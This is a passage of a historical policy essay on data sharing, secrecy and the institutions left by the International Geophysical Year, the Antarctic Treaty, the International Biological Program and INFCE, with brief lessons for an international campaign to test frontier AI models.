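According to Korsmo's earlier history of the IGY's origins, the US Navy expected the decisive fighting of a future war to take place where Soviet ships and submarines entered the Atlantic, in waters such as the Norwegian and Barents seas. It therefore needed reliable data on those waters and the ability to operate in sea ice. A submerged submarine's crew cannot navigate by the stars, so it needs good charts of the sea floor, and water temperature and saltiness affect how far away other vessels can hear the submarine.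 The Army saw the Arctic as the most direct line of attack on the Soviet Union. The ionosphere mattered to every service because it carried their long-distance radio.

Olšáková notes that experts could also use geophysical observations from the IGY to estimate the size of an opponent's nuclear tests.

American officials saw the intelligence value of international research early. *A benchmark for the environment* (Goossen, 2020) describes a report on science and foreign relations that Lloyd Berkner submitted to the State Department days after the dinner of April 1950. In a confidential appendix, Berkner treated international collaboration as an intelligence asset and recommended watching American scientists who worked with foreign colleagues to learn about foreign technology. Goossen concludes that Western planners played down military uses in public so that other countries would join. The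 evidence for this is strong for the Americans, but Goossen's conclusion explains less about Uruguay or Switzerland, where national committees and governments were more worried about being left behind by their neighbours.

According to Aronova, the planners got permission to share data by distinguishing between "basic data" and "final products". Basic data were single readings, such as the height of an ionospheric layer at noon, which supposedly had no value without their context and could safely go to an enemy. Final products, such as reports that interpreted the readings, could remain classified. The reasoning was weak, because the purpose of the IGY was to put thousands of readings together, and an enemy with competent geophysicists could use them to write its own report. The distinction still worked diplomatically. The armed forces wanted data from the other side's territory, scientists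 wanted to reduce what was kept secret, and the distinction gave both a reason to agree.

### Closed territory

Each country in the IGY ran its own stations, and the organizers did not try to open borders to foreign observers. A Soviet station in the Arctic could therefore contribute without an American seeing it, but outsiders had to trust readings they could not check in person.

Some scientists did have to cross frontiers, and their plans sometimes met political objections. Denmark and South Africa protested against East German participation in 1956 and objected to particular plans, including an expedition to Greenland. But Norway approved a Polish expedition to Svalbard the same year, and its researchers found that one glacier had thinned by 75 metres since 1920.

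The most damaging case may have been in Antarctica. The Soviet committee asked Australia for permission to fly aircraft through, and Australia neither granted nor refused it during the IGY. Soviet expeditions therefore had to use aircraft small enough to bring by ship. According to Bulkeley, the Soviet Antonov-2 could carry about 2 tonnes near sea level, while the big American transport could carry 27 tonnes. The Soviet parties relied on trains of tractors and sledges to reach the interior, in temperatures as low as −50°C, and fuel was a constant problem. Some journeys in 1956 and 1957 ended short of their goals. The lack of permission to fly was only one of several causes. The Soviet teams also lacked experience at that altitude, and their early equipment was poor.

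### Satellites and the right to fly over other countries

On 29 July 1955 the White House announced that the United States would launch satellites for the IGY. Geophysicists wanted them to measure the upper atmosphere and determine positions on the ground. Goossen writes that the Defense Department supported the programme mainly to establish a precedent for later military spacecraft. States controlled the airspace above their territory, but nobody had settled how high that control reached. A reconnaissance satellite would have to pass over the Soviet Union, whose government might well call it an intrusion. The Soviet government would find it harder to object if scientific satellites had already crossed many countries without complaint. The CIA endorsed launching during the IGY partly because it would provide "a clearly established peaceful motive".

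The Americans planned cautious orbits, between 33° north and 33° south. The southern tip of the Soviet Union lay at about 35° north, so the satellites would never have passed directly over it. Sputnik 1, which the Soviet Union launched on 4 October 1957, ranged to 65° on either side of the equator and crossed most of the inhabited world, including the United States. The launch in effect set the precedent for satellite overflight that the US government had wanted.

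The Soviet Union shared much less about its rockets than the Americans did. At Barcelona in September 1956, the head of the Soviet IGY committee confirmed that a satellite project existed but gave no details. A written outline arrived in June 1957. Richard Porter, who chaired the American satellite panel, noted on his copy twelve points that the Americans had disclosed and the Soviets had not, among them launch sites, tracking systems and instruments. This was partly because the Soviet IGY committee had promised data it did not have. Rocket engineers and a separate Academy group ran the satellite programme, and Bulkeley could find no trace of any activity by the committee's own working group on rockets.

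The best-known grievance, over radio frequencies, was partly the result of an American mistake. The Americans had proposed that all IGY satellites transmit on one frequency, so that a single network of receivers could follow them. At a conference in Washington that began on 30 September 1957, they learned that Sputnik would use two others. When it went up a few days later, Western scientists had to adapt their equipment in a hurry. But the Soviet committee had sent the frequencies to Washington six weeks earlier. The letter arrived, but for unknown reasons its contents never reached the panel that needed them. A Soviet magazine for radio amateurs had also published details of the planned signals that summer, but Western analysts of the Soviet Union missed them.

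Once satellites were in orbit, observers on both sides tracked them and shared the positions fairly freely. Soviet and American directors of visual tracking had already exchanged telescopes in June 1957. The Soviet Academy asked foreign stations to send sightings directly to its computer centre, and American administrators encouraged their partners to comply. The centre soon handled 40 or more observations a day, about a third of them from abroad. By the end of 1958, according to Goossen, more than 400 stations around the world had observed the nine spacecraft launched for the IGY.

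Sharing a satellite's measurements was harder than sharing its position. Day went to Moscow in January 1958 to settle the rules for the guide to the data centers, but the two sides could not agree. A working group also failed to settle them at the Moscow assembly that July, and the final text, published in 1959, recorded the disagreement. One unresolved question was whether a station that picked up signals from another country's satellite should send the original recordings to that country, and how soon. The Soviet Union had more to lose because it lacked its own stations in much of the world, especially in the southern hemisphere, while the United States had friendly governments along its tracking network, from Chile to South Africa and Australia.

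This may have affected the IGY's greatest discovery, the Van Allen belts of charged particles trapped around the Earth. James Van Allen's group at the University of Iowa found them with American satellites in 1958. When the question of data came up in 1959, Van Allen said he thought better access to recordings was not why his group made the discovery first. He had an interest in that answer, but Bulkeley offers no evidence against it.

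### Operation Argus

The belts also gave the American military an idea for an experiment, or at least made one easier to understand. A charged particle in a magnetic field spirals around the field lines. The Earth's field lines run from one hemisphere to the other and crowd together towards the poles, where the stronger field turns the particle back. The particle can therefore bounce between north and south for a long time while drifting around the planet. If a nuclear weapon exploded above most of the atmosphere, electrons from its radioactive debris should become trapped in the same way and spread within hours into a thin shell around the Earth.

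Scientists theorized that very powerful explosions could make such a shell intense enough to destroy a ballistic missile flying through it, and that smaller explosions might disable satellites or communications on the ground. In March 1958, President Eisenhower approved a secret test, Operation Argus. In August and September, the last months of the IGY, the US Navy fired three missiles with low-yield warheads from a ship in the South Atlantic.

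Monitoring equipment on Explorer IV, an IGY satellite, detected the shell together with special military observers and ordinary IGY stations, confirming the theory. Analysts concluded that the United States would have to redesign its warheads and missile defences. The Americans had obtained a result of great military importance partly with instruments that belonged to a programme of open exchange.

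The American IGY administrators who helped with Argus feared a Soviet backlash for withholding data, and scientists pressed the military to release the results. The military declassified the operation in 1959. The US National Academy of Sciences held a symposium in Washington on the scientific effects of artificial radiation at high altitude and published the findings in the normal series of IGY reports. Officials presented the operation as a success for peaceful civilian science, although it had involved three secret nuclear explosions.

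Scientists outside the project got the results within about a year. Although this delay was short, the secrecy made the IGY's record of the Earth's natural condition in 1957–58 harder to interpret. Until the announcement, anyone who studied the upper atmosphere using readings from those weeks had no way of knowing that nuclear explosions had caused some of what they saw, so they could not correct for it.

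### What got through

The American IGY committee had reason to complain about any gaps in Soviet data sharing, but a survey it received in May 1959 described the flow of data from the Soviet Union as "considerable" and "very good", and above the world average in several disciplines. The survey rated auroras and glaciology as weak, and rockets and satellites as still unsatisfactory. In 1960 the Soviet World Data Center B published a full count of the data it had received and sent. It listed none for rockets and satellites, although it was officially responsible for them.

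The weak spots in auroras and glaciology were probably due to construction delays rather than secrecy. Both subjects depend on polar stations, and at the end of 1957 these delays meant that 18 Soviet stations in the Arctic were still not recording 38 types of data. Countries may mistake such gaps in a rival's data for concealment.

Governments exchanged readings most readily when the readings described nature and each side needed data from the other's stations, as with the ionosphere and the Earth's magnetism. They held back much more when the data would have shown what their own machines could do. Nuclear radiation was sensitive for a similar reason, and it was the one IGY discipline in which the Soviet committee took no part. By Aronova's account, every discipline had military uses, yet governments still exchanged large parts of the data in all but a few, so the sensitivity of a subject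 as a whole mattered less than one might expect.

Olšáková writes that both sides often delayed publishing even the data they had agreed to share, and sometimes withheld it outright. At the Moscow assembly in 1958, the Soviet delegates complained that reports on radiation were coming out late. Their colleagues sharply reminded them that the centers had agreed not to compete over who published first.

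Secrecy clearly did some harm to satellite work, since researchers could not compare instruments or combine recordings as they had planned. The harm to other fields is hard to estimate because no list exists of the observations that governments never declared. The military work on gravity and the sea floor may have included a good deal that geophysicists would have wanted.

Judging by Aronova's research, more was lost because shared data went unused than because data was kept secret. Scientists at the time never used most of what the World Data Centers collected, and much of it still lies in archives. The records came as tables, curves, maps and pictures, and there were far too many for people to go through by hand. The centers were late to get computers, and the Soviet side put much of its hope in machines for searching microfilm. By the 1960s the centers held the largest collection of environmental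 data geophysicists had ever assembled, but getting useful information out of it was still extremely difficult.

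## The institutions the IGY left behind

CSAGI, the committee that ran the IGY, dissolved in 1959, but much of what it had started continued. The World Data Centers kept collecting data in their original subjects and added new ones, such as soils in 1966 and tsunamis in 1969. At its largest, the system had 52 centers in 15 countries. China, which had stayed out of the IGY, set up several centers in 1988.

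ICSU, the federation of scientific unions behind the campaign, appointed a panel in 1968 to set common rules for the centers. The host countries still paid, so each archive depended on its host's continuing interest. In the United States, Cornell University passed the aurora archive to a government data center in 1967. The Department of Energy closed its center for atmospheric trace gases in 2017, and another laboratory took over the files.

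In 2008 ICSU's general assembly voted to replace the centers with a World Data System, which began work the next year. Most of the old centers joined. The new system is a federation of archives that must meet agreed standards for preserving data and providing access to it. In 1957 the centers' main work had been copying records and mailing them to other continents, but by 2008 the internet had made most of that unnecessary.

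### Committees for Antarctica and for space

ICSU also created two committees in 1958, while the IGY was still running, because scientists in both fields wanted to keep working together after it ended. One was SCAR, the Special (later Scientific) Committee on Antarctic Research, which was to draw up a research programme for the whole region around the pole, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Scientists and politicians fall into step*. Its 12 original members were the countries that had worked in Antarctica during the IGY, and its first president was Georges Laclavère, the French officer who had sent the Soviet committee the papers for the 1955 Paris meeting. SCAR still coordinates research and advises the governments that manage the continent.

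COSPAR, the Committee on Space Research, had a harder start. The Soviet Union objected that the first membership rules gave its allies too few seats, and in 1959 ICSU rewrote them so that each superpower in effect chose one of the two vice-presidents. The American vice-president was Richard Porter, who had chaired the American satellite panel during the IGY. At a COSPAR meeting in March 1959, Porter offered to have NASA launch other countries' experiments, and an American rocket launched Britain's first satellite three years later. COSPAR still holds large assemblies and maintains the guidelines that space agencies follow to avoid carrying microbes to other planets. It did not try to make either superpower share rocket designs or launch plans, which it had no power to do.

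### Stations and the carbon dioxide record

Governments kept some IGY stations and abandoned others. The Soviet Union left Sovetskaya, in the Antarctic interior, early in 1959, but Russia still runs Vostok and the United States still runs its South Pole station. British scientists kept measuring ozone at Halley Bay, a base built for the IGY, and in 1985 they used the long record to show that the ozone layer above it was thinning sharply each spring.

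The best-known series of measurements began in March 1958 on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. Charles David Keeling of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, whose work there received IGY funding, set up an instrument that shines infrared light through a tube of air. Carbon dioxide absorbs some of the light, so the amount absorbed shows how much of the gas is present. Keeling repeatedly checked the instrument against bottles of gas with a known carbon dioxide content, so readings taken decades apart can be compared.

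The first readings were around 313 parts per million (ppm). They rose until May, then fell until autumn as plants in the Northern Hemisphere took up carbon dioxide, and the whole swing was roughly 6 ppm. The underlying rise at the time was only about 0.8 ppm a year. Keeling had nine months of readings at Mauna Loa before the IGY ended, during which the long-term rise would have come to

0.8 × 9/12 = 0.6 ppm,

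or about a tenth of the seasonal swing. The IGY by itself could not have revealed the trend there. Roger Revelle, the director of Scripps, had originally wanted a snapshot that someone could repeat in a decade or two, while Keeling wanted to measure continuously. In 1964, budget cuts stopped the readings for a few months. The US government began its own parallel series in 1974, so the record no longer depended on a single group. The annual average rose from 316 ppm in 1959 to about 425 ppm in 2024.

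### Antarctica before the treaty

Governments had been arguing over Antarctica for decades when the IGY began. Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway claimed about three-quarters of the continent between them, and the Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlapped on the Antarctic Peninsula. In 1952 Argentine servicemen fired warning shots at a British party there. Britain took the dispute to the International Court of Justice in 1955, but Argentina and Chile rejected the court's jurisdiction. The United States and the Soviet Union recognized none of the claims and reserved the right to make their own.

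Research made the territorial dispute worse, as the three rivals mapped and surveyed the peninsula to show that each knew it best. Dodds (2010), in *Guest editorial—the 1959 Antarctic Treaty*, describes this as a "science war". To settle the dispute, the United States had proposed a form of international rule in 1948, and Chile had suggested suspending all claims for five to ten years, but neither plan won enough support.

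Plans for the IGY revived the problem of territorial claims in Antarctica, because everyone expected a rush of new stations. *The Eisenhower Administration's Formulation of U.S. Antarctic Policy, 1953-1959* (Dobransky, 2014) describes the debate in Washington. In July 1954, the National Security Council's planners recommended announcing an American claim. President Eisenhower thought this premature and preferred to negotiate with friendly claimants, excluding the Soviet Union. The policy he approved acknowledged that Antarctica had "little or no present economic value".

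Soviet expeditions arrived for the IGY and built their main base, Mirny, on the coast of the Australian claim. In the summer of 1957–58 they opened two more stations far inland. Howkins (2008), in *Frozen Empires*, found in American archives that the CIA was certain the Soviets would stay after the campaign.

The IGY also led the United States to delay announcing an Antarctic claim. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 328th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) records a policy of announcing no claim until the IGY was no longer a major factor, and then announcing the claim in full.

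### Deciding to include the Soviet Union

American, Australian, British and New Zealand officials began meeting secretly in Washington in the second half of 1957. According to Howkins, the Americans first wanted eight countries to run Antarctica without the Soviet Union, and wanted to announce an American claim at the same time. The British thought that excluding the Soviets was diplomatically impossible and that a new claim would provoke a Soviet one.

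The US Navy disliked both internationalization and delay. It was spending heavily at McMurdo, inside the New Zealand claim, and at a meeting on 10 January 1958 Admiral Arleigh Burke worried about "building a house on someone else's lot" (US State Department, *Memorandum of Discussion at a Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting*, 1958). Two weeks later, Burke objected that the Soviets did not keep agreements. Paul Daniels, the diplomat in charge, replied that an international arrangement would at least give the United States a better chance to see what the Soviets were doing (US State Department, *Memorandum of Discussion*, 24 January 1958).

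The National Security Council (1958) settled the matter on 6 March. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the meeting that he too had wanted to exclude the Soviet Union and claim territory. He had changed his mind because he saw no way to remove the Soviets except by force, and most other countries would not support leaving them out. He now wanted to keep military bases off Antarctica. Eisenhower warned that inspection would be a very tough problem.

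On 3 May 1958 the United States invited eleven other countries to negotiate: the seven claimants plus Belgium, Japan, South Africa and the Soviet Union. In *Statement by the President Concerning Antarctica*, Eisenhower (1958) explained that these were the countries doing scientific work in Antarctica for the IGY, and that the aim was to continue the same cooperation after 31 December.

Choosing members by their research also helped the organizers exclude countries they didn't want. India had tried to raise Antarctica at the United Nations in 1956 and did so again in 1958, and the British and Americans wanted to keep the question out of the General Assembly. Howkins quotes the British ambassador's hope that a test of "direct and substantial interest" would exclude "Soviet puppets and other undesirables". A country could show such an interest by doing research, so the rule looked neutral, but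 it kept out nearly all the unwanted countries.

### What the twelve governments agreed

Representatives of the twelve countries met in secret about sixty times before the formal conference opened in Washington on 15 October 1959. For much of that time, the Soviet representatives refused to discuss anything of substance. At the conference, Argentina tried to limit freedom of research and proposed a ban on nuclear explosions. The United States had wanted to allow explosions after notice and consultation, but it accepted the ban when the Soviet Union and Chile backed Argentina. All twelve countries signed the treaty on 1 December, and it took effect on 23 June 1961.

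The Antarctic Treaty has only 14 articles, printed in full in the United Nations' *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961). Article I reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes and bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, but it allows military personnel and equipment for research. The American programme could hardly have continued otherwise, because the Navy supplied it. Article V bans nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste.

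Articles II and III of the Antarctic Treaty continue the IGY's scientific arrangements. Members keep the freedom of investigation they had during the campaign, share their plans, exchange staff between stations, and make observations and results freely available. The treaty covers more than the IGY's rules, which applied to measurements but not conclusions. Its requirements are also looser, because members must share and exchange only as far as is "feasible and practicable".

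Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty leaves territorial claims unresolved. By signing, a country neither gives up its own claim nor recognizes anyone else's. No country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one while the treaty is in force, and nothing a country does during that time counts for or against a claim. Before the treaty, a claimant had reason to build huts as proof of ownership and to object when other countries built them. Under Article IV, a new Soviet station in territory Australia claimed gave the Soviet Union no legal advantage, so Australia could tolerate it.

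Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty provided for inspections, which the IGY had lacked. IGY participants had to trust readings from places they could not visit. Under the treaty, each of the twelve original parties may appoint observers, who can enter any station and check any equipment at any time, and may also observe from the air. Members must give advance notice of expeditions. Both superpowers accepted these terms in Antarctica years before they accepted anything similar at home, probably because they had little in Antarctica to keep secret.

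The Antarctic Treaty has no expiry date, though people often say, as Howkins does, that it was to last 30 years. Article XII let any voting member call a review conference once 30 years had passed. Beck's *Fifty years on* shows how newspapers, and even diplomats who had taken part in the negotiations, changed "reviewed" to "terminated". When the 30 years ended in 1991, nobody asked for a review.

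### How much the IGY caused

The usual account gives the IGY most of the credit for the Antarctic Treaty. *Issues in Science and Technology* calls the treaty a direct result. Berkman (2010), in *Common interests in the international space of Antarctica*, argues more carefully that science stimulated by the IGY connected the superpowers. The choice of treaty members supports this view, as does the treaty's wording, since both the preamble and Article II name the IGY as the model.

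Bulkeley (2009), in *The political origins of the Antarctic Treaty*, calls this account a "creation myth" that flatters earth scientists but contains an important truth. Beck quotes Henry Dater, an American official, writing privately in July 1959 that science was "the shield behind which these activities are carried out". John Heap, who spent nearly thirty years on polar affairs at the British Foreign Office, later denied that the negotiators had altruistic motives. He thought they gained little from the treaty but stood to lose a good deal without it. Moore (2008), in *Particular generalisation*, likewise finds that American policy was mainly strategic, and gives some credit to the anti-nuclear movement.

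The dates support the strategic account. Howkins dates the start of the four-power talks to August 1957, and the minutes of the January meeting mention conversations in October. By either date, the campaign was at most a few months old, too early for its success to have changed many minds. Officials were already discussing how to contain the Soviet Union, which remained their main subject.

But the IGY had helped create the situation they were discussing. It gave the Soviet Union an accepted reason to build stations on land that Australia claimed, and made it awkward for anyone to object. It delayed an American claim that might have prompted others. Its closing date also forced governments to decide what would happen next. Without the campaign, the Soviet Union might still have gone to Antarctica, since it had already said it would not recognize any settlement reached without Soviet participation,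 but a treaty as early as 1959 seems unlikely.

The IGY also let governments try setting aside their territorial disputes in Antarctica before committing to this by treaty. Dodds argues that claimants accepted foreign stations partly because they were agreeing to only eighteen months. Activities during the IGY were supposed to have no political consequences, and Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty turned that understanding into law. Chile's proposal to suspend claims had failed in 1948, but by 1959 the twelve governments had worked under a similar arrangement and no claimant had lost its claim.

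Howkins adds another cause, that the expeditions found nothing worth mining. Glaciologists showed that the ice was too thick, and meteorologists showed that the weather was too harsh. The unclaimed sector turned out to be mostly under water, which made the United States less interested in claiming it. British officials, who were cutting costs across a shrinking empire, concluded that exclusive ownership wasn't worth the expense. The findings mostly confirmed what US officials had written in 1954, so they probably mattered less in Washington than in London. They mattered less still in Argentina and Chile, where the public considered the peninsula part of their country regardless of what it contained. Antonello's *Australia, the International Geophysical Year and the 1959 Antarctic Treaty* describes a similar attachment to sovereignty in Australia, which the IGY did little to change.

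The IGY therefore made agreement easier partly by lowering the value of what governments were arguing over. Measurements of frontier AI could have the opposite effect, because a test showing that a model is more capable than anyone thought gives a government more reason to want exclusive control of it.

### What the campaign did not prevent

At its meeting on 6 March 1958, about halfway through the IGY, the National Security Council accepted Soviet participation in Antarctica and then discussed how to beat the Soviet Union in space. Eisenhower's science advisers listed military advantage and national prestige among the reasons for exploring space. The first launch vehicles would be Jupiter and Thor missiles with extra stages, followed by the larger Titan or Atlas. One adviser, Herbert York, thought a probe to Mars in 1962 might be the first thing the United States could count on doing before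 the Russians. He expected an effective programme to cost $275 million a year at first and perhaps $650 million by 1965.

The IGY probably sped up the space race, because it gave the United States and the Soviet Union a public deadline for launching a satellite. It did nothing to slow missile building, which often involved the same engineers. The goodwill also didn't spread far beyond Antarctica. The Antarctic Treaty was signed a few months after Nikita Khrushchev's visit to the United States, at a good moment in relations between the superpowers, and Beck thinks this timing was lucky. Five months after the signing, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and crises over Berlin and Cuba followed. If the negotiations had taken another year, they might well have failed.

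### Why some of it lasted

SCAR, COSPAR and the data centers survived the closing of CSAGI because ICSU could serve as their parent organization. But ICSU had little money and could not have kept any station open. Each station needed a government or laboratory with its own reasons to fund it, and where such a backer hesitated, as at Mauna Loa in 1964, the work stopped.

Institutions were also more likely to survive if people kept needing new data. The network that sent out solar alerts during the IGY survives as the International Space Environment Service, because operators of satellites, radio links and power grids still want warning of magnetic storms. Fewer people regularly used the measurements from 1957–58, and the World Data Centers would have had much less to do if they had archived only those.

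The Antarctic Treaty gives governments a reason to keep funding Antarctic research. Under Article IX, a country that joins after the original signatories can vote only while it carries out substantial research in Antarctica, for example by running a station. Poland joined in 1961 but got its vote only in 1977, the year it opened a station. China joined in 1983, opened its first station in February 1985 and had a vote by October. Leary and Jabour, in *The resilience of scientific co-operation as a foundational principle*, describe science as what states must contribute to take part in governing the continent. Of the 58 countries that had joined by 2024, only 29 had a vote. In the 1980s, Malaysia and other former colonies complained at the United Nations that a small club was deciding the continent's future.

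## Two later campaigns, in ecology and nuclear energy

Biologists were thinking about a campaign of their own before the IGY ended. According to *Big Science and Big Data in Biology* (Aronova, Baker and Oreskes, 2010), insiders usually date the idea to March 1959, when Lloyd Berkner discussed it with the president of ICSU and the Italian geneticist Giuseppe Montalenti. ICSU's board proposed an International Biological Year that October. The planners soon decided that even eighteen months was too short to collect enough biological data, and the International Biological Program (IBP) ran from 1964 to 1974.

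Unlike geophysicists, who all studied the Earth, biologists had to find a common subject. ICSU's first list covered human heredity, plant breeding and threatened natural communities, which were the interests of the people promoting the programme. Conrad Waddington, who took over the international biologists' union in 1961, at first wanted to stop the programme, but he then helped narrow it to ecology, and in particular to biological productivity. This is the rate at which living things turn sunlight into organic matter that people might eat.

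Many of the ecologists who would have to do the work disliked this choice. David Livingston, a zoologist at Duke University, thought the IGY had succeeded because it dealt with genuine geophysical problems, while productivity and human welfare mattered to biologists mainly as citizens. Lamont Cole of Cornell called the IBP a "boondoggle". He saw nothing in it that required international cooperation, and no reason to do the studies simultaneously. A magnetic storm reaches stations worldwide at about the same time, but ecologists can measure a forest in Oregon this year and one in Poland the next without losing much.

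### Disagreement over what to measure

The planners had some warning that data collected by different methods would be hard to combine. Research ships had collected plankton during the IGY, and in 1961 two scientists tried to assemble the results at the American data center for oceanography. Some crews had measured how much radioactive carbon the microscopic plants in a sample took up, some had measured pigments, and others had estimated the total mass of plankton. The two scientists could publish a coherent collection only by leaving out vast amounts of data.

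Gordon Riley, a biological oceanographer, told the IBP's planners that standardizing these methods would be a waste of time. Laboratories could presumably agree on how to run the radiocarbon test, but the plants release part of what they produce into the water, where the test doesn't detect it. "We are not sure yet just what it is we need to measure," he wrote. The botanist Raymond Fosberg found most methods for measuring productivity so unconvincing that he thought making any of them standard would be catastrophic, and he wanted ecologists to keep inventing new ones.

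Roger Revelle, who led the American planning, accepted part of this criticism. He told Congress that the IGY's geophysicists had been in a "straightforward business", whereas biologists still had to find out what kinds of measurements to make. The planners still pressed for common standards but didn't get them. Marine ecologists kept using several versions of the radiocarbon test and reported results in units that often could not be converted.

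Max Dunbar, a marine biologist, complained about this at an IBP assembly. Some researchers gave the carbon that plants took up per square metre of sea surface per day, and others gave it per cubic metre of water per year. Suppose a team finds that plants take up *A* milligrams a day beneath each square metre, and that they grow down to a depth of *z* metres. The yearly figure per cubic metre is then

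*P* = 365 × *A* ÷ *z*,

but only if *A* and *z* stay the same all year. With *A* at 500 and a depth of 50 metres, *P* is 3,650 milligrams. If the plants reach only 25 metres, it is 7,300. A reader who knows neither the depth nor the season can't make the conversion, and Dunbar said that researchers often left out the information needed.

Even a unit that everyone accepted could leave out what biologists wanted to know. Many IBP studies tracked energy through an ecosystem, which let them compare very different organisms on one scale. The zoologist Dennis Crisp objected that a calorimeter, which measures the heat something gives off when it burns, can't distinguish a good steak from an old boot.

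### What happened to the data

The most ambitious American projects studied five large regions, or biomes: tundra, grassland, desert, coniferous forest and eastern deciduous forest. Field scientists in each biome were to supply measurements for a computer model of the entire ecosystem. Revelle wanted data centers from the beginning, with uniform data sheets for each field. But most project proposals mentioned data banks only in their closing lines, and even the best-organized project, on grassland, set one up late.

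By mid-1973 the biome projects had accumulated 1,182 datasets containing nearly six million measurements. Most of the datasets were still held by the scientists who had collected them. An independent evaluation for the US National Academy of Sciences found that researchers preferred to exchange data through personal contacts, that data formats were missing or ignored, and that some researchers did not want to release their data at all. Reluctance was probably a smaller problem than the way the data had been collected. More than 95% of the researchers the evaluators contacted had given data to the modelling teams, but they had collected it without knowing what sampling methods and formats the models required.

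The funding system made this harder to fix. During the IGY, the American committee's panels had decided which projects received congressional funds. In the IBP, government agencies chose the projects and paid scientists directly, so the national committee had little power over researchers who ignored its standards. Field biologists also resented working for the modellers and complained of spending their time "clipping and weighing" grass for a data bank.

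The models did not work as planned either. The Academy reported in January 1975 that the biome studies had gathered masses of data without establishing the causes and effects that would explain how ecosystems work. Aronova and her co-authors think the program's reputation as a failure is too harsh, because the program trained nearly two thousand scientists in ecosystem studies and gave the subject a lasting place in American universities.

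The IBP also led to the Long-Term Ecological Research program, which the US National Science Foundation started in 1980, partly at former IBP sites. It grew from six sites to 26 by 2005. Its organizers planned data management from the start, and the foundation made documentation, archiving and sharing a condition of funding. Each site could fit its research to local conditions while the network worked towards common standards. The program solved much of the IBP's data problem, but to do so it gave up the fixed closing date that defines a campaign. The history by Aronova and colleagues mainly covers the United States, so it offers less evidence of how well the IBP worked elsewhere.

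People planning an AI campaign would face much the same difficulty as the ecologists, since AI test scores have no common unit. Two models with the same overall score may also be good at different things, like Crisp's steak and boot. Fosberg's warning also applies, because testers who froze their methods for eighteen months might spend most of that time using tests they already knew were poor.

AI testers have one great advantage over ecologists, who could not make copies of a lake. Institutes in twelve countries can test identical copies of a model if its developer permits it. When two institutes get different results with different methods, each can run both methods on the same model to look for the cause. A campaign could therefore allow some variety in methods, provided that every institute also ran a common set of tests and recorded its settings in an agreed form. Judging by the IBP,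 planners should settle that form before testing begins and make funding depend on its use.

Cole's objection is harder to answer. One well-funded institute could run most AI tests without stations around the world. The scientific case for involving many countries is weaker than it was for the IGY, so the argument for involving them depends more on the need for results that rival governments trust. Some governments can also get access to models that others can't.

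### A study of how nuclear power could spread weapons

Politics dominated the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE) of 1977–80. The nuclear fuel cycle runs from mining uranium to disposing of used fuel, and two of its steps can also supply a weapons programme. Enrichment raises the proportion of the kind of uranium that splits most easily. Most power reactors need only slightly enriched uranium, but further enrichment makes it usable in a bomb. Reprocessing separates plutonium from used fuel, and that plutonium can go into new fuel or a weapon. Many governments also planned to build fast breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume and would make a limited supply of uranium last much longer.

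The IAEA (2005) recounts that India's 1974 nuclear test and the oil crisis made these plans more alarming, because governments expected nuclear power to grow very quickly. France had agreed to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan, and West Germany was selling Brazil both enrichment and reprocessing technology. In April 1977 President Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States and proposed an international study of the fuel cycle. Allies with their own reprocessing plans were angry. Japan was about to open a plant at Tokaimura and needed American permission to reprocess American fuel there.

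Joseph Nye, who designed much of Carter's policy, had worked on the use of international studies when he was a professor. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Joseph Nye, 1987*, he said he hadn't realized he would need the idea so soon. American and Japanese officials agreed to study safer ways of running the Tokaimura plant and later reported the results to INFCE, which gave both governments time to settle their dispute.

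Forty countries attended the organizing conference in Washington in October 1977, and 66 had joined by the time INFCE closed in February 1980, according to Skjoldebrand's *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation*. The European Commission's *International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE)* (1980) lists the Soviet Union, India, Pakistan, Israel and South Africa among the participants, but not China. Eight working groups covered subjects from uranium supply to waste disposal. Skjoldebrand, who coordinated the IAEA's technical contributions, counts 134 working-group meetings and about 25,000 pages of report material. *INFCE and US non-proliferation policy* (1980) gives only 61 meetings, with 519 experts from 46 countries. Its lower figures may leave out subgroup meetings and countries that joined without sending experts.

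Participants agreed at the start that INFCE would be a technical study and "not a negotiation", with results that would not commit anyone. They also promised to respect each country's existing choices about nuclear fuel. These terms allowed governments with opposing policies to join, and the working groups finished without dissenting reports. According to the final communiqué, the lack of dissenting reports did not mean that every member agreed with every word.

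INFCE had a fixed task and ended when the task was done, but it was only partly a research campaign. Its groups mostly collected and compared existing estimates and technical analyses, whereas IGY stations had made new observations. INFCE therefore offers little evidence about whether countries can measure something together, but more about what happens when rival governments have to agree on technical conclusions that affect their industries.

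### The conclusions and the forecasts

INFCE found that no fuel cycle was free of weapons risk or best for every country. It concluded that countries could store used fuel safely and dispose of it without reprocessing, and that recycling plutonium in ordinary reactors would save little money at best. Breeders might make economic sense for some countries if they became cheaper. Participants also agreed on lowering the enrichment of fuel for research reactors, which required little of the commercial power industry.

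The groups examined ways of making plutonium harder to misuse, such as keeping it mixed with uranium or making it too radioactive to handle easily. Hanrahan (1980), in *Summary of INFCE Overview Report*, a memorandum for the US nuclear regulator, reports that INFCE concluded these measures would greatly reduce the risk of theft but do much less to stop a government. Scheinman (2004), in *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, reprinting an essay from 1981, explains that a state could reverse the change or build a secret plant. INFCE judged inspections more important than technical fixes, and thought shared ownership of sensitive plants might help even more.

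The forecasts were the weakest part of INFCE. Drawing partly on governments' estimates, it projected between 850 and 1,200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity outside the communist countries in 2000. The US Department of Energy expected 550 to 750. In 2000 the whole world, including the former communist countries, had about 350.

High forecasts helped the case for breeders, because they implied that uranium would run short. INFCE estimated that reactors would need between 117,000 and 208,000 short tons of uranium oxide in 2000, depending on how fast nuclear power grew and which reactors countries built. Under the best conditions, mines might reach a peak of 143,000 to 156,000 tons a year in the 1990s. That would cover the low estimate of demand but fall short of the high one by a quarter or more. A government that wanted breeders had good reason to submit a high estimate of its own nuclear growth,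 but self-interest can't explain the whole error, because the American forecast was also far too high.

### Did INFCE change anything?

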